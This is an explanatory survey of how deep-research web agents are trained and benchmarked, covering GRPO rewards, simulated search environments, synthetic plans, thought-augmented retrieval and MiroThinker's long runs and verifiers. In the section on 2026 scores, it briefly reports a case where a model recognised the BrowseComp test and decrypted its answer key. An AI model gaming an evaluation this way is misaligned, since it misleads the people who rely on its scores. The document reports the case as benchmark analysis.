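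The questions were synthetic too. Software built a network of linked facts from web pages and tables, picked out part of it, wrote a question about that part, and made the clues vaguer. In one published example, the answer is the 12th Cavalry Regiment. To find it, the solver must identify an army officer from his report on a mineral discovery, work out which regiment he commanded, trace that regiment through a name change, and find the regiment it swapped places with in the 1930s.

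The team says this process needs no human annotation, but another of its published examples shows the risk. The question asks by what percentage the silicon–nitrogen bond lengthens when a methyl group replaces one of the three silyl groups in trisilylamine, and which orbital interaction weakens most. The official answer leaves out the percentage and names an interaction with a silicon–carbon bond. Neither molecule has such a bond, because the methyl group attaches to the nitrogen. If training uses this answer, a model that gets the chemistry right gets no reward. We can't infer the error rate from one bad example, but it is a strange one to publish.

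### Reinforcement learning from right and wrong answers

In the RL stage, the model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating other agents' searches. For each question, the current model makes G separate attempts, and attempt i earns a reward R_i of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Good sources or a sensible search earn nothing by themselves. The team adapted a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase

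```
J(θ) = E[ (1 / Σ_i |H^i|) Σ_i Σ_j min( r_ij A_ij, clip(r_ij, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A_ij ) ]

A_ij = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)
```

Here i runs over the attempts, j runs over the tokens in an attempt, and |H^i| is the number of tokens in attempt i. A_ij, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt did than its group's average. Suppose the model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25, so every token in the two correct attempts has an advantage of 0.75 and every token in the other six has −0.25. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely in the same context, and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The team also used a leave-one-out version, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. In a group of eight, this multiplies every advantage by 8/7.

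The ratio r_ij compares a token's probability under the model being updated with its probability under the model that produced the attempt. Clipping this ratio limits how much one update can change the model. Because the Tongyi team always sampled attempts from the latest version of the model, the ratio stayed at 1 and clipping had little effect.

If all eight attempts at a question succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The team therefore removed questions that the model always or never solved. During training, the team kept replacing questions that had become too easy with harder ones that the improved model could sometimes solve. Qu and colleagues used a similar rule for LiteResearcher, keeping a question only if between one and seven of eight attempts were correct.

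When a whole run gets a single reward, a pointless search in a successful run gets as much credit as the search that found the answer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* (2025) describes one refinement, which gives earlier steps less reward. In a correct run of T steps, step i receives r × γ^(T−i), where r is the reward for the final answer and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.95, the first step would get about 0.81r in a 5-step run and about 0.38r in a 20-step run. This favours shorter routes to the answer, but it doesn't identify the useless steps.

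Training on every failed attempt also sometimes caused the model to collapse after a long period of training. The Tongyi team therefore left out some failures, such as attempts that reached the length limit before giving an answer. These attempts may contain good research, so penalizing every token in them would be a mistake.

The context limit also changed what the model learned. The team compared RL runs with limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens. The model with the 64,000-token limit earned the highest reward and its attempts grew longer during training, while those of the model with the 32,000-token limit grew shorter. The comparison favoured the largest limit because the team had used a model with that limit to choose the questions for all three runs.

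### Leaving tool outputs out of the loss

The model writes only part of a trajectory, since the observations come from its tools. If RL treats all the tokens alike, a correct answer makes the model more likely to generate the text of the web pages it read. This doesn't help it find the next answer, and could teach it to make up search results. The observations can also be much longer than the thoughts, so they could dominate the update.

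Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues published earlier in 2025, dealt with this problem by masking the retrieved text. The model still reads that text, and its next thought depends on it, but the training calculation skips those tokens. Jin and colleagues trained models to search a copy of Wikipedia several times while reasoning, with a reward based only on the final answer. Models trained with the mask did better than those trained without it. Search-R1 showed that this method could teach a model when to search and what to search for, though on much shorter tasks than BrowseComp.

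The RL formula in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* sums over every token in the trajectory and has no mask to exclude observations. However, the ratio r_ij makes sense only for tokens the model chose, and the team's supervised samples already treat the thought and tool call as output and everything earlier as input. Masking observations during RL would be consistent with both. It would also be a change from 2022, when Yao and colleagues fine-tuned their smaller models to reproduce whole trajectories, including observations.

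The Tongyi team concluded that good data and a stable environment matter more to RL than the choice of algorithm. For example, if a search service fails during an attempt, the model may get zero reward for a good query. To experiment cheaply, the team built an offline search environment from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, and the reward rose there much as it did with live search. After RL, the team averaged the parameters of several versions of the model to make the final one.

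### Scores in 2025 and 2026

These are some of the scores that the team published in October 2025, in per cent:

| Agent | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4 | 32.9 | 70.9 |
| OpenAI deep research | 51.5 | 26.6 | 67.4 |
| OpenAI o3 in a ReAct loop | 49.7 | 24.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 in a ReAct loop | 30.0 | 29.8 | 63.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet in a ReAct loop | 12.2 | 20.3 | 68.3 |

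Tongyi's figures are averages over three runs, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam covers only the 2,154 questions without images. The results were strong for a small open model, but both OpenAI systems scored higher on BrowseComp, the hardest search test.

A year later, single agents score more than twice as high on BrowseComp. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* leaderboard in November 2026 with 92.1%. Meituan's LongCat-2.5 follows at 91.9%, using only a search tool and a browsing tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which Steel.dev's leaderboard lists as a single-agent score. Claude Opus 5 scores 90.8%.

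These agents also do far more work per question than Tongyi's did. Kimi K3.1 Pro could take up to 500 steps and LongCat-2.5 up to 1,024. Claude Opus 5 had a budget of 10 million tokens, and its harness compressed the history whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. Smaller models have also improved. In September 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported 84.0% for AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model that could take up to 1,500 turns.

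According to Steel.dev, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 91.2% when its harness compressed the history at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% when it kept everything in a window of a million tokens. This bears directly on the Tongyi team's choice of a simple design, since the plain growing history does almost as well as a managed one when the model is strong and the window is large enough. A team of agents can still score higher than a single agent. In a table from R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team.

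Differences of a point or less between the top scores mean little, because developers mostly tested their own models, with different tools and budgets. Some answers have also leaked onto the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers appeared in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, and that in some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted its answer key. Such cases are harder to allow for when nobody catches them, but their effect on the score can be small when developers do. In a correction to the model's system card, Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong, which lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

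### Training on a simulated web

RL with live search is slow and expensive because the model makes many attempts at every question and each attempt can involve hundreds of searches. Search companies charge for these requests and limit how fast customers can send them, so beyond a certain point more computing power doesn't speed up training.

An alternative is a local copy of the web. For LiteResearcher, Qu and colleagues collected about 32 million pages and built a search engine that answered a query in about 0.15 seconds, roughly ten times as fast as an online one. Their model made 73.2 million tool calls during RL, none of them to the live web. The researchers deleted each page they had used to write a question, so the agent had to find the fact somewhere else. The finished model had only 4 billion parameters. It scored 71.3% on GAIA, about the same as Tongyi, but just 27.5% on a sample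 of BrowseComp questions.

Chen, Faria and colleagues took this further in *DR Tulu 2* (2026). They begin with a collection of documents and at least 100 starting points, such as names or user queries. A research agent explores the collection from each starting point and writes a question and a way to check the answer. Software then predicts what another agent would search for when trying to answer the question, and downloads the resulting pages once. The local copy therefore includes dead ends and distractions as well as the evidence. All later searches in training run on this copy.

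They built three of these environments, for general web search, finance and science, and compared training in them with training on live search:

| | Live search | Simulated search |
|---|---|---|
| Search cost | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Waiting time for searches, per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

Before training, the accuracy was 27.5%. Searches in the simulation cost about 260 times less, and the model it produced did at least as well on the real web.

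The final model, DR-Tulu2-4B, went through RL in all three environments without first imitating a stronger model. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, slightly above Tongyi's 43.4%, and averaged 49.3% over ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open research agent. The researchers say it beats agents nearly ten times its size, which is true of total parameters. But Tongyi uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token, so the two models need similar computation for each token. DR-Tulu2-4B also started from a newer base model, Qwen3.5-4B, which may account for part of its advantage.

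Two of the experiments help explain why the simulation works. With the same training questions, the model learned more from the expanded collection than from a fixed one such as Wikipedia, which supports the Tongyi team's view that the environment matters. More surprisingly, training with a weaker search engine produced an agent that did better on the live web. An agent that always finds the right page on its first search gets little practice at recovering from failed searches, and the researchers found that the weaker engine led to more persistent searching.

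### Is online RL necessary?

A cheaper option is to skip live attempts. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good research agent doesn't need online RL, in which the model keeps making new attempts as it learns. In the paper's trial of online RL on an 8-billion-parameter model, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

They trained OffSeeker, another 8-billion-parameter model, on a fixed set of data instead. It first imitated 33,000 trajectories from stronger proprietary models. Then it made several attempts at each of a set of questions, and a model judge scored them. The researchers paired the two best attempts at each question with the two worst, and after filtering had about 21,000 pairs. For each pair, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduces the loss

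L = −log σ(β[Δ(T⁺) − Δ(T⁻)]), with Δ(T) = log π_θ(T) − log π_ref(T).

T⁺ is the better trajectory and T⁻ the worse one, π_ref is the model before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as T⁺ becomes more likely relative to T⁻, compared with π_ref. As in RL, the model learns from its own successes and failures, but this stage doesn't use new trajectories from the improved model.

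DPO raised OffSeeker's score from 47.6% to 51.5% on GAIA and from 10.6% to 12.8% on BrowseComp. With these scores, OffSeeker beat some larger agents from 2025 that were trained with online RL, such as WebSailor-32B, which scored 10.5% on BrowseComp, but it was still far behind Tongyi. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size as OffSeeker trained with online RL, scored higher on BrowseComp (14.6%) but lower on GAIA.

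Comparing the same agent before and after online RL shows more directly what the training adds. Zhou and colleagues list two such comparisons, which show that online RL can help a lot but doesn't always. The 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 rose from 24.4% to 35.3% on BrowseComp and from 66.0% to 74.1% on GAIA. The 9-billion-parameter DeepDive barely improved on BrowseComp, from 5.6% to 6.3%, and its score fell slightly on the Chinese version of the test. DeepDive may have succeeded too rarely to learn much from its own attempts.

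Offline training also saves less than it appears to. OffSeeker reports zero search costs in training, but the agents that produced the 33,000 demonstrations had to search the real web, averaging 11 tool calls per question. The strongest argument for offline training was the price of live search, and DR Tulu 2 cut that to less than $20 while keeping the repeated attempts.

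## SynPlanResearch-R1: planning and the choice of tools

A plain ReAct agent, such as Tongyi DeepResearch, keeps its plan in its thoughts and can change it in a later thought when a search rules out an approach. Yao and colleagues compare this to a cook who finds there is no salt and uses soy sauce instead.

The harness doesn't store the model's plan or make the model follow it. The model can easily revise the plan, since it writes a new thought after every observation. But if the model tends to give up after one search, nothing in the loop corrects this. SynPlanResearch-R1, a training method from March 2026, addresses this tendency. Designers in 2023 were more worried about the cost of running the loop, and some had the model write the whole plan first.

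### Writing the whole plan first

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this without tools. They told GPT-3 to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out. The model wrote the plan and the solution in one call, and a second call extracted the answer. Average accuracy on six sets of maths problems rose from 70.4% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 72.9% with this prompt, and to 76.7% with more detailed instructions.

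*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to tools. A planner model writes every tool call in advance, using placeholders such as #E1 for results it doesn't have yet. Software then runs the calls and fills in the placeholders, and a solver model writes the answer from the plan and the results.

The following example is invented. The question is: "How old was the architect of the Ostrand Theatre when it opened?" A planner might write:

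```
#E1 = Search[architect of the Ostrand Theatre]
#E2 = Search[date of birth of #E1]
#E3 = Search[opening date of the Ostrand Theatre]
```

The first search finds that a firm, Holm & Vester, designed the theatre. Because the plan can't change, the second search is still for the firm's date of birth, and it returns 1902, the year the firm opened for business. The third search finds that the theatre opened in May 1931. The solver may answer 29, or it may detect the problem, but it can't search again.

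A ReAct agent can start with the same plan and abandon it after one search:

| Model call | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the architect, then the date of birth, then the opening date | Search for the architect | The firm Holm & Vester designed it |
| 2 | A firm has no age, so find out who led the design | Search for the lead architect | Maren Holm |
| 3 | Now the date of birth | Search for Holm's birth | January 1889 |
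| 4 | Now the opening | Search for the opening date | May 1931 |
| 5 | Subtract | Answer: 42 | (end of run) |

ReAct gets the right answer with five model calls, while ReWOO uses two and gets it wrong. Plan-and-Solve also uses two, but it can't search, so both dates have to come from the model's memory.

If ReWOO's solver detects the problem and the system starts again with a new plan, it makes four model calls in total, still fewer than ReAct. In general, ReAct needs n + 1 model calls for n tool calls made one at a time, while a plan-first system that replans r times needs 2(r + 1). Planning first therefore uses fewer model calls when tool results rarely force a new plan. On a BrowseComp question, where almost every result changes the next query, a plan-first system could easily need more model calls than ReAct.

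Xu and colleagues designed ReWOO mainly to save tokens. ReAct sends the model the whole history at every call. If the fixed part of the prompt has p tokens and each step adds s, ReAct uses kp + s·k(k − 1)/2 input tokens over k calls, while ReWOO uses about 2p + ks for k steps. With p = 2,000 and s = 1,000, a 50-call ReAct run uses about 1.3 million input tokens and a 50-step ReWOO run about 54,000. Model providers now commonly reuse their computation for text that hasn't changed since the last call, so the repetition costs much less than it did in 2023.

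On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, GPT-3.5 used about 2,000 tokens per question with ReWOO and 9,800 with ReAct. ReWOO was also slightly more accurate, at 42.4% against 40.8%, and averaged 60.9% over six benchmarks, against 58.3% for ReAct. Surprisingly, planning without seeing tool results did not reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues labelled 100 failures of each method and found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct also ran out of its 4,096-token context in 18 cases, often after alternating between two tools that had both failed.

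So ReWOO's advantage came partly from the weakness of the model running the loop. The HotpotQA questions also suited ReWOO, since most need only two articles. It failed when a plan wrongly assumed, for example, that a person's Wikipedia entry would give an age. Xu and colleagues concede that the method becomes impractical when the planner knows little about its environment. To put a vase in a safe in ALFWorld, the planner would have to list every drawer and shelf where the vase might be. Hard research questions usually present a similar problem, because the planner doesn't know in advance where the information is.

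### Explicit plans inside the loop

*DeepPlanner* (Fan, Yao et al., 2025) requires a ReAct agent to state a plan in its first turn and allows it to revise the plan later. During training, the model was much less certain of its next token when planning than at other times (an average entropy of 0.78 versus 0.32). *DeepPlanner* therefore makes larger RL updates on uncertain tokens. It also gives extra weight to the correct attempt with the fewest tool calls, provided that attempt made at least two.

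This agent averaged 67.1% across seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for the same agent trained with ordinary RL. DeepResearcher, a similar agent with no required plan, scored 63.4%. The plan itself may therefore have added only about one percentage point, the difference between the last two scores, although DeepResearcher was trained on more than twice as many questions.

An agent may not follow a written plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then passed each plan to an ordinary ReAct loop. On three benchmarks covering household tasks, websites and software bugs, the agents carried out the steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. In the household game, they followed almost no plan of eight or more steps. Agreement between the software that checked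 the runs and human annotators was only modest, though the annotators agreed no better with each other.

Departing from a plan is sometimes right, as in the theatre example. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed more of their subgoals when they rewrote their plans after exploring a website, even though the new plans matched human plans less closely than the first ones did. Oota and colleagues also compared systems that kept a fixed plan with systems that revised it after each step. Revision helped all three models in the household game, but two of the three repaired more software bugs with a fixed plan.

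Planning too often can hurt as well. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama model in two game-like environments and found that planning at intervals worked better than planning before every action or never planning. They argue that constant replanning makes an agent switch between goals and retrace its steps. A research agent learns something new from most of its actions, so it probably needs to replan more often than a player in a familiar game. However, none of these three studies tested web research.

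### Random plans as training data

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from two problems with research agents: they answer after too few searches, and they rarely open the pages they find. With a standard ReAct prompt, Qwen3-32B averaged 1.35 searches per question and opened about one page for every twenty questions.

RL doesn't easily cure this, because a model in RL learns only from its own attempts. If it makes 16 attempts at a question and never opens a page, it can't discover that opening one would have helped. Zeng and colleagues therefore changed the examples that the model imitates before RL begins. They made the examples in four steps:

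1. **Draw a random plan.** The plan is a sequence of three to eight tool calls, such as search, open, open, search. The first is always a search, and each later one is a search or a page visit with equal probability.
2. **Push a model to follow it.** They put the plan in Qwen3-32B's prompt, but the model followed it only 28% of the time. So they also began each thought with a cue for the next tool, for example that several links looked promising and one might be worth inspecting. The model then finished the thought and wrote the call. With cues it followed the plan 77% of the time, and its tool calls rose from 1.4 to 4.4 per question.
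3. **Filter the attempts.** They made 16 attempts at each question, each with its own random plan, and kept those with a correct answer and a valid format.
4. **Rewrite the thoughts.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the stock phrasing with shorter, more natural text and left the actions unchanged.

SynPlanResearch-R1 fine-tuned two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on the results and then trained them with RL on about 9,600 questions. The finished agent receives no plan or cues.

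The synthetic plans specify the order of the tools but not what to look for, and the software draws them without looking at the question, so calling this "planning" is a slight overstatement. The agent learns something closer to a habit of investigating further before it answers. It must still work out the content of its plan in its own thoughts.

### Did the extra exploration help?

The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Scores measure the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, as percentages. The multi-hop column averages HotpotQA and three similar benchmarks, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and WebWalkerQA requires finding information within websites. Agents get four tries per question in the GAIA column, so those scores aren't comparable with Tongyi's.

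| Method | Multi-hop | GPQA | WebWalkerQA | GAIA | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, then answer | 31.5 | 16.3 | 28.7 | 13.0 | 26.3 |
| Search-o1 (prompting only) | 42.6 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 25.7 | 37.5 |
| Synthetic examples, repeated fine-tuning, no RL | 51.4 | 42.5 | 35.3 | 41.7 | 46.4 |
| Search-R1 | 58.4 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 51.2 |
| SimpleDeepSearcher | 61.9 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 54.7 |
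| SynPlanResearch-R1 | 65.0 | 47.5 | 47.4 | 51.0 | 58.0 |

SimpleDeepSearcher, the strongest baseline, trains on carefully selected questions. Zeng and colleagues report a 6.0% relative improvement over it, or 3.3 points. The gain was largest on GAIA and WebWalkerQA, where opening pages is most useful. The 4-billion-parameter version beat the same baseline by 2.9 points.

They then removed or changed parts of the method one at a time:

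| Change | Multi-hop | GPQA | WebWalkerQA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 47.5 | 47.4 | 51.0 |
| Six tool calls allowed instead of eight | 62.4 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 50.2 |
| Less randomness in RL attempts | 59.2 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| Unfinished attempts count as failures | 63.1 | 45.7 | 43.2 | 49.7 |
| No rewriting of thoughts | 64.8 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 50.7 |
| No cues | 60.9 | 51.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
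| Search tool only | 62.6 | 37.4 | 44.2 | 43.0 |

Removing the cues lowered scores by about four to six points in three of the four columns, so pushing the model to follow the plans was worthwhile. On GPQA, however, the score rose by 3.6 points without them, and Zeng and colleagues do not explain why. Making the RL attempts less random lowered scores the most overall, which fits their view that the agent's main problem is a lack of exploration.

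SynPlanResearch-R1 also tracked tool use during RL. Models that started RL without the synthetic examples, or with ordinary ones, made fewer tool calls throughout and ended with lower scores. This doesn't show that the random tool order matters, because the synthetic examples were also longer, and long examples chosen without any random plan might have worked as well. It is also unclear how far the result extends to agents that make hundreds of calls, since this one could make only eight.

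SynPlanResearch-R1 is somewhat at odds with DeepPlanner, which favours the correct attempt with the fewest calls. SynPlanResearch-R1 may suit an agent that hardly searches and needs to explore more, while DeepPlanner may suit one that already searches a lot and may need to make fewer unnecessary calls.

One published run shows how an agent can fail to revise its plan even inside the loop. The task was to name the director of the second film in a British series of James Bond parodies. An agent trained on ordinary examples correctly identified the series as *Johnny English*, but it also generated a nonexistent sequel from 2000, *Johnny English Strikes Back*. It searched for that film's director, found pages about *Johnny English Strikes Again*, a 2018 film by David Kerr, and answered "David Kerr". The different title and date should have led it to revise its plan. The SynPlanResearch-R1 agent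 searched for the series first, then for the second film, then checked the list of directors and correctly answered "Oliver Parker".

### How the agent picks a tool

The model chooses a tool by naming it in a tool call, guided only by its training and the tool descriptions in its prompt. In SynPlanResearch-R1, the model writes each call in JSON, giving *web_search* a query or *crawl_webpage* a URL.

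Small models can format tool calls incorrectly. When this happened, Zeng and colleagues at first returned an error message and let the model continue. This worked for the 8-billion-parameter model, but after about 40 RL steps the 4-billion-parameter model often began to produce so many malformed calls that training crashed. They switched to ending any attempt with a malformed call immediately and penalizing it.

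As in Tongyi DeepResearch, searching and opening a page are separate tools, because full pages are long. The model uses the titles and snippets to decide which results to open. In one GAIA puzzle about a missing piece of a Rubik's cube, the agent needed to know which colours are on opposite faces. Two searches returned only general descriptions. The agent then opened the Wikipedia article and found the answer there.

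The page tool also affects what the agent can do next. SynPlanResearch-R1's tool strips out menus, images and links, and drops fragments of fewer than ten words. This saves tokens, but the agent can't follow links between pages and may lose a date that stood alone in a table. Fan and colleagues use a page tool that reads a document piece by piece, summarises what is relevant and decides whether to continue, which moves some reading decisions out of the main loop.

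When Xu and colleagues added tools that HotpotQA didn't need, accuracy tended to fall. They examined 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools and incorrectly with seven. In 17 of them, it misused a tool, for example by looking up a celebrity on the restaurant review site Yelp. These tests used GPT-3.5, and newer models choose tools better, but each tool's description also takes up context, which is one reason some harnesses now load tools only when a task needs them. Zhou and colleagues give OffSeeker four tools: web search, page visits, Wikipedia search and code execution.

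### Giving the search tool the agent's thought

When the agent searches, it usually sends only a short query, although it has just written a paragraph about what it is looking for and why. In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), several of whom had built BrowseComp-Plus, sent the search tool both the query and the paragraph.

In the paper's example, an agent looking for a musician searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". Given only those words, an ordinary search tool returned pages about video game studios. The agent's thought also included that the target was a composer, that earlier searches had identified the award in the question as a Grammy, and that the style was probably progressive house.

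The search tool is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that software can compare a query with each document. Chen and colleagues gave it the current thought τ_t joined to the query q_t. Such models normally train on queries alone, so they made new training data by running Tongyi DeepResearch on existing questions. At each search they collected 50 results, added documents known to help with the question, and had a language model that knew the answer rank them all. The top document became the positive example and the bottom seven became negatives. They used only runs that ended in a correct answer, which gave 5,238 training examples. Training reduces

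L = −log( e^(s⁺/T) / (e^(s⁺/T) + Σ e^(s⁻/T)) ),

where s⁺ is the similarity between the thought with its query and the positive document, s⁻ is the same for a negative one, the sum runs over the negatives, and T is 0.01. The loss falls as the positive document moves closer and the negatives move away.

They tested the result on BrowseComp-Plus with three agents and no further training of the agents themselves. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

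| Search tool | Tongyi DeepResearch | gpt-oss-120B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 34.0 | 36.0 | 33.3 |
| Original embedding model, query only | 48.7 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Original model, thought and query | 55.5 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained model, query only | 59.4 | 59.2 | 57.5 |
| Trained model, thought and query (AgentIR) | 66.3 | 67.0 | 64.7 |

Once the search tool has been trained, adding the agent's thought to the query raises every agent's score by about seven or eight points. Without training, the gain varies from 0.4 to 6.9 points, and training on queries alone helps more than adding the thought does. The agents also needed fewer searches. Tongyi's average fell from 31.0 to 25.9. The thoughts require no extra generation, because the agent writes them anyway.

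Adding all the earlier thoughts and queries gave worse results (63.1% for Tongyi) than using the current thought alone. The current thought already repeats many of the useful findings and tends to leave out failed guesses, which the full history reintroduces.

These results bear on the dispute over whether the content of an agent's thoughts matters. A separate program finds better documents when it receives the thoughts, so they must contain useful information about the search, but this doesn't prove that the agent's own choices depend on them. The method requires control of the search tool, so an agent that searches through Google can benefit only by putting more of its thought into the query.

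## MiroThinker: long runs, checking and stopping

In November 2025 the AI developer MiroMind released an open agent that could make 600 tool calls per question, compared with 128 for Tongyi DeepResearch and eight for SynPlanResearch-R1. MiroMind's *MiroThinker* (2025) treats the number of tool interactions as a third thing to scale, alongside model size and context length. Four months later, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) argued that longer runs don't reliably help, and added checks on the agent's steps and answers.

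The argument for more interactions is that they let outside information correct the model. If a model only reasons for longer without tools, an early mistake can spread through everything that follows. Each tool call brings in new text that may contradict the mistake, so a longer search should give the agent more chances to find out that it is wrong.

### Fitting 600 calls into one context window

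MiroThinker has a context window of 256,000 tokens. Spread evenly over 600 steps, that is about 430 tokens per step, which is too little for a thought, a tool call and the contents of a web page. The agent therefore runs the ReAct loop on an edited history. At step t the model sees

C_t = {(τ_i, a_i, ô_i) : i = 1, …, t − 1},

where ô_i is the observation o_i if i ≥ t − 5, and empty otherwise. Every thought and action stays in the context, but only the five latest observations do. A page that the agent reads at step 3 has gone by step 9.

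MiroMind reports that dropping the older observations did not reduce accuracy. This fits MiniMax's finding that M2 needs its old thoughts, since MiroThinker keeps its thoughts and discards only the pages. But discarding pages makes checking harder. If the agent begins to doubt a date at step 50 and has discarded the source page, it has only what it wrote in its thoughts, and it must reopen the page to be sure.

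### How MiroMind trained it

The training had three stages. In the first, the model imitated trajectories from other models, some running a single ReAct loop and others working as a team of agents. In the second, it learned from pairs of trajectories, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer, using the same DPO method as OffSeeker. MiroMind did not favor trajectories of a particular length or with a fixed number of planning steps, because it had found that such rules introduce biases.

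The last stage was RL with GRPO. The reward for a trajectory H on question x was

R(x, H) = α_c R_correct(H) − α_f R_format(H),

where the first term rewards a correct answer, the second penalises a failure to follow the required format, and the two α's set their weights. Before each update, the team removed correct attempts with long strings of network errors or needless retries. It also removed wrong attempts in which the agent had repeated an action in a loop or given up without exploring. The second filter has an odd consequence: the agent gets no direct penalty for looping or for quitting early, because those attempts never reach the update.

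Long runs also cause a problem in RL. Some attempts finish in minutes while others need hundreds of turns, and MiroMind's system starts an update as soon as enough attempts have finished. Attempts at hard questions can therefore enter the training data late or rarely. In the 2026 version, the team prioritized slow attempts to keep them in the data.

### Does accuracy rise with the number of calls?

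These are the 2025 scores, in per cent, with Tongyi DeepResearch for comparison:

| Agent | Tool calls allowed | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | 128 | 43.4 | 32.9 | 70.9 |
| MiroThinker 8B | 600 | 31.1 | 21.5 | 66.4 |
| MiroThinker 30B | 600 | 41.2 | 33.4 | 73.5 |
| MiroThinker 72B | 600 | 47.1 | 37.7 | 81.9 |

The main evidence for interaction scaling is a comparison of the 30-billion-parameter model before and after RL. After RL, its runs were much longer on four benchmarks, and its accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher on average. MiroMind describes this as a consistent relationship between interaction depth and performance.

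However, RL changed the model as well as the length of its runs. The trained model may also write better queries or read pages more carefully, and either could explain part of the gain. A cleaner test would vary only the call limit for one trained model, for example 50, 100, 200 and 600 calls. OpenAI's launch chart for deep research came closer to this because it varied the number of calls.

Nothing in the reward favours long runs, so the runs presumably grew because longer searches found the right answer more often, which supports MiroMind's case. But the 30-billion-parameter MiroThinker scored about two points below Tongyi on BrowseComp, the benchmark that depends most on persistence, even though it could make nearly five times as many calls. MiroMind also lists the quality of tool use as one of the model's limitations, because some of the extra calls after RL added little or repeated earlier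 ones.

### Better steps instead of more steps

The 2026 report shifts the emphasis to what MiroMind calls effective interaction. MiroMind trained its new model, MiroThinker-1.7, on single steps in an additional mid-training stage. In some examples, the model saw only a question and had to write a plan and the first tool call. A judge model rejected plans that copied the question into the search box, packed too many conditions into one query or guessed the answer too soon. For other examples, the team took one turn from a successful trajectory, rewrote it to make its reasoning clearer, and trained the model on that turn alone.

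MiroMind compared MiroThinker-1.7-mini with the earlier MiroThinker-1.5 of the same size. Across five benchmarks, the new model performed 16.7% better with about 43% fewer rounds of interaction. On Humanity's Last Exam, it performed 17.4% better with 61.6% fewer rounds.

The two reports are compatible, since more calls may help a given model while better training reduces the number it needs. Similarly, a larger model usually does better than a smaller one with the same training, but DR-Tulu2-4B beat much larger agents. The comparison shows that the number of tool calls is a poor guide to which of two different agents is better.

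MiroMind still allowed long runs. It cut the limit for one attempt on BrowseComp from 600 turns to 300, but an agent that reached the limit without a valid answer could now start again up to five times, for a maximum of 1,800 turns on one question.

### Four kinds of reflection

Developers use the word "reflection" for several different things. The invented question about the demolished bridge, from the discussion of Tongyi DeepResearch, can illustrate four of them:

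| Kind of reflection | What happens |
|---|---|
| Inside an ordinary thought | After reading two pages, the model writes that their opening dates disagree |
| Critique before an action | The model proposes counting the days from 1890. A critique points out that nothing confirms that date, so the model searches instead |
| Check of the finished answer | The agent has an answer. A check looks for a source for each date, and sends the agent back if one is missing |
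| Fresh attempt informed by a failed one | The answer was wrong. The model writes a note that it confused completion with opening, then starts again with the note in its context |

The plain ReAct loop relies entirely on reflection inside a thought, which needs no extra components. But nothing in the loop makes the agent reflect. The 2022 agent that kept repeating the same thought and action could have caught the repetition at any step, but it didn't.

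A harness can have the model critique each action before running it. *MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about images by searching the web. After the model proposes an action, the harness can prompt the model to check whether the query is a good one, whether it repeats an earlier step and whether another tool would be better. The model can then change the query or switch tools. The critique is optional and adds a model call to each step. The paper's main experiments compare models and training data, so they don't show what the critique contributes.

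MiroThinker-H1, the version of MiroThinker-1.7 with added checks, has a local verifier that also checks individual steps. MiroMind added it because a ReAct agent by default takes the step its model finds most probable. On a hard question, this can lead the agent to search only for confirmation of its first idea. The local verifier prompts the agent to consider other routes and get feedback from its tools before settling on one.

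H1's global verifier checks finished answers by gathering the chain of evidence behind each one. If the evidence is insufficient, it has the agent fill the gap or try again. When the system reaches its computing limit, it chooses the answer with the most complete and reliable evidence. This relies on answers being easier to check than to find, which is true of BrowseComp by design. WebGPT chose among many drafts in a similar way. The global verifier also makes H1 less clearly a single agent, because a system that compares several separate attempts is somewhat like a team.

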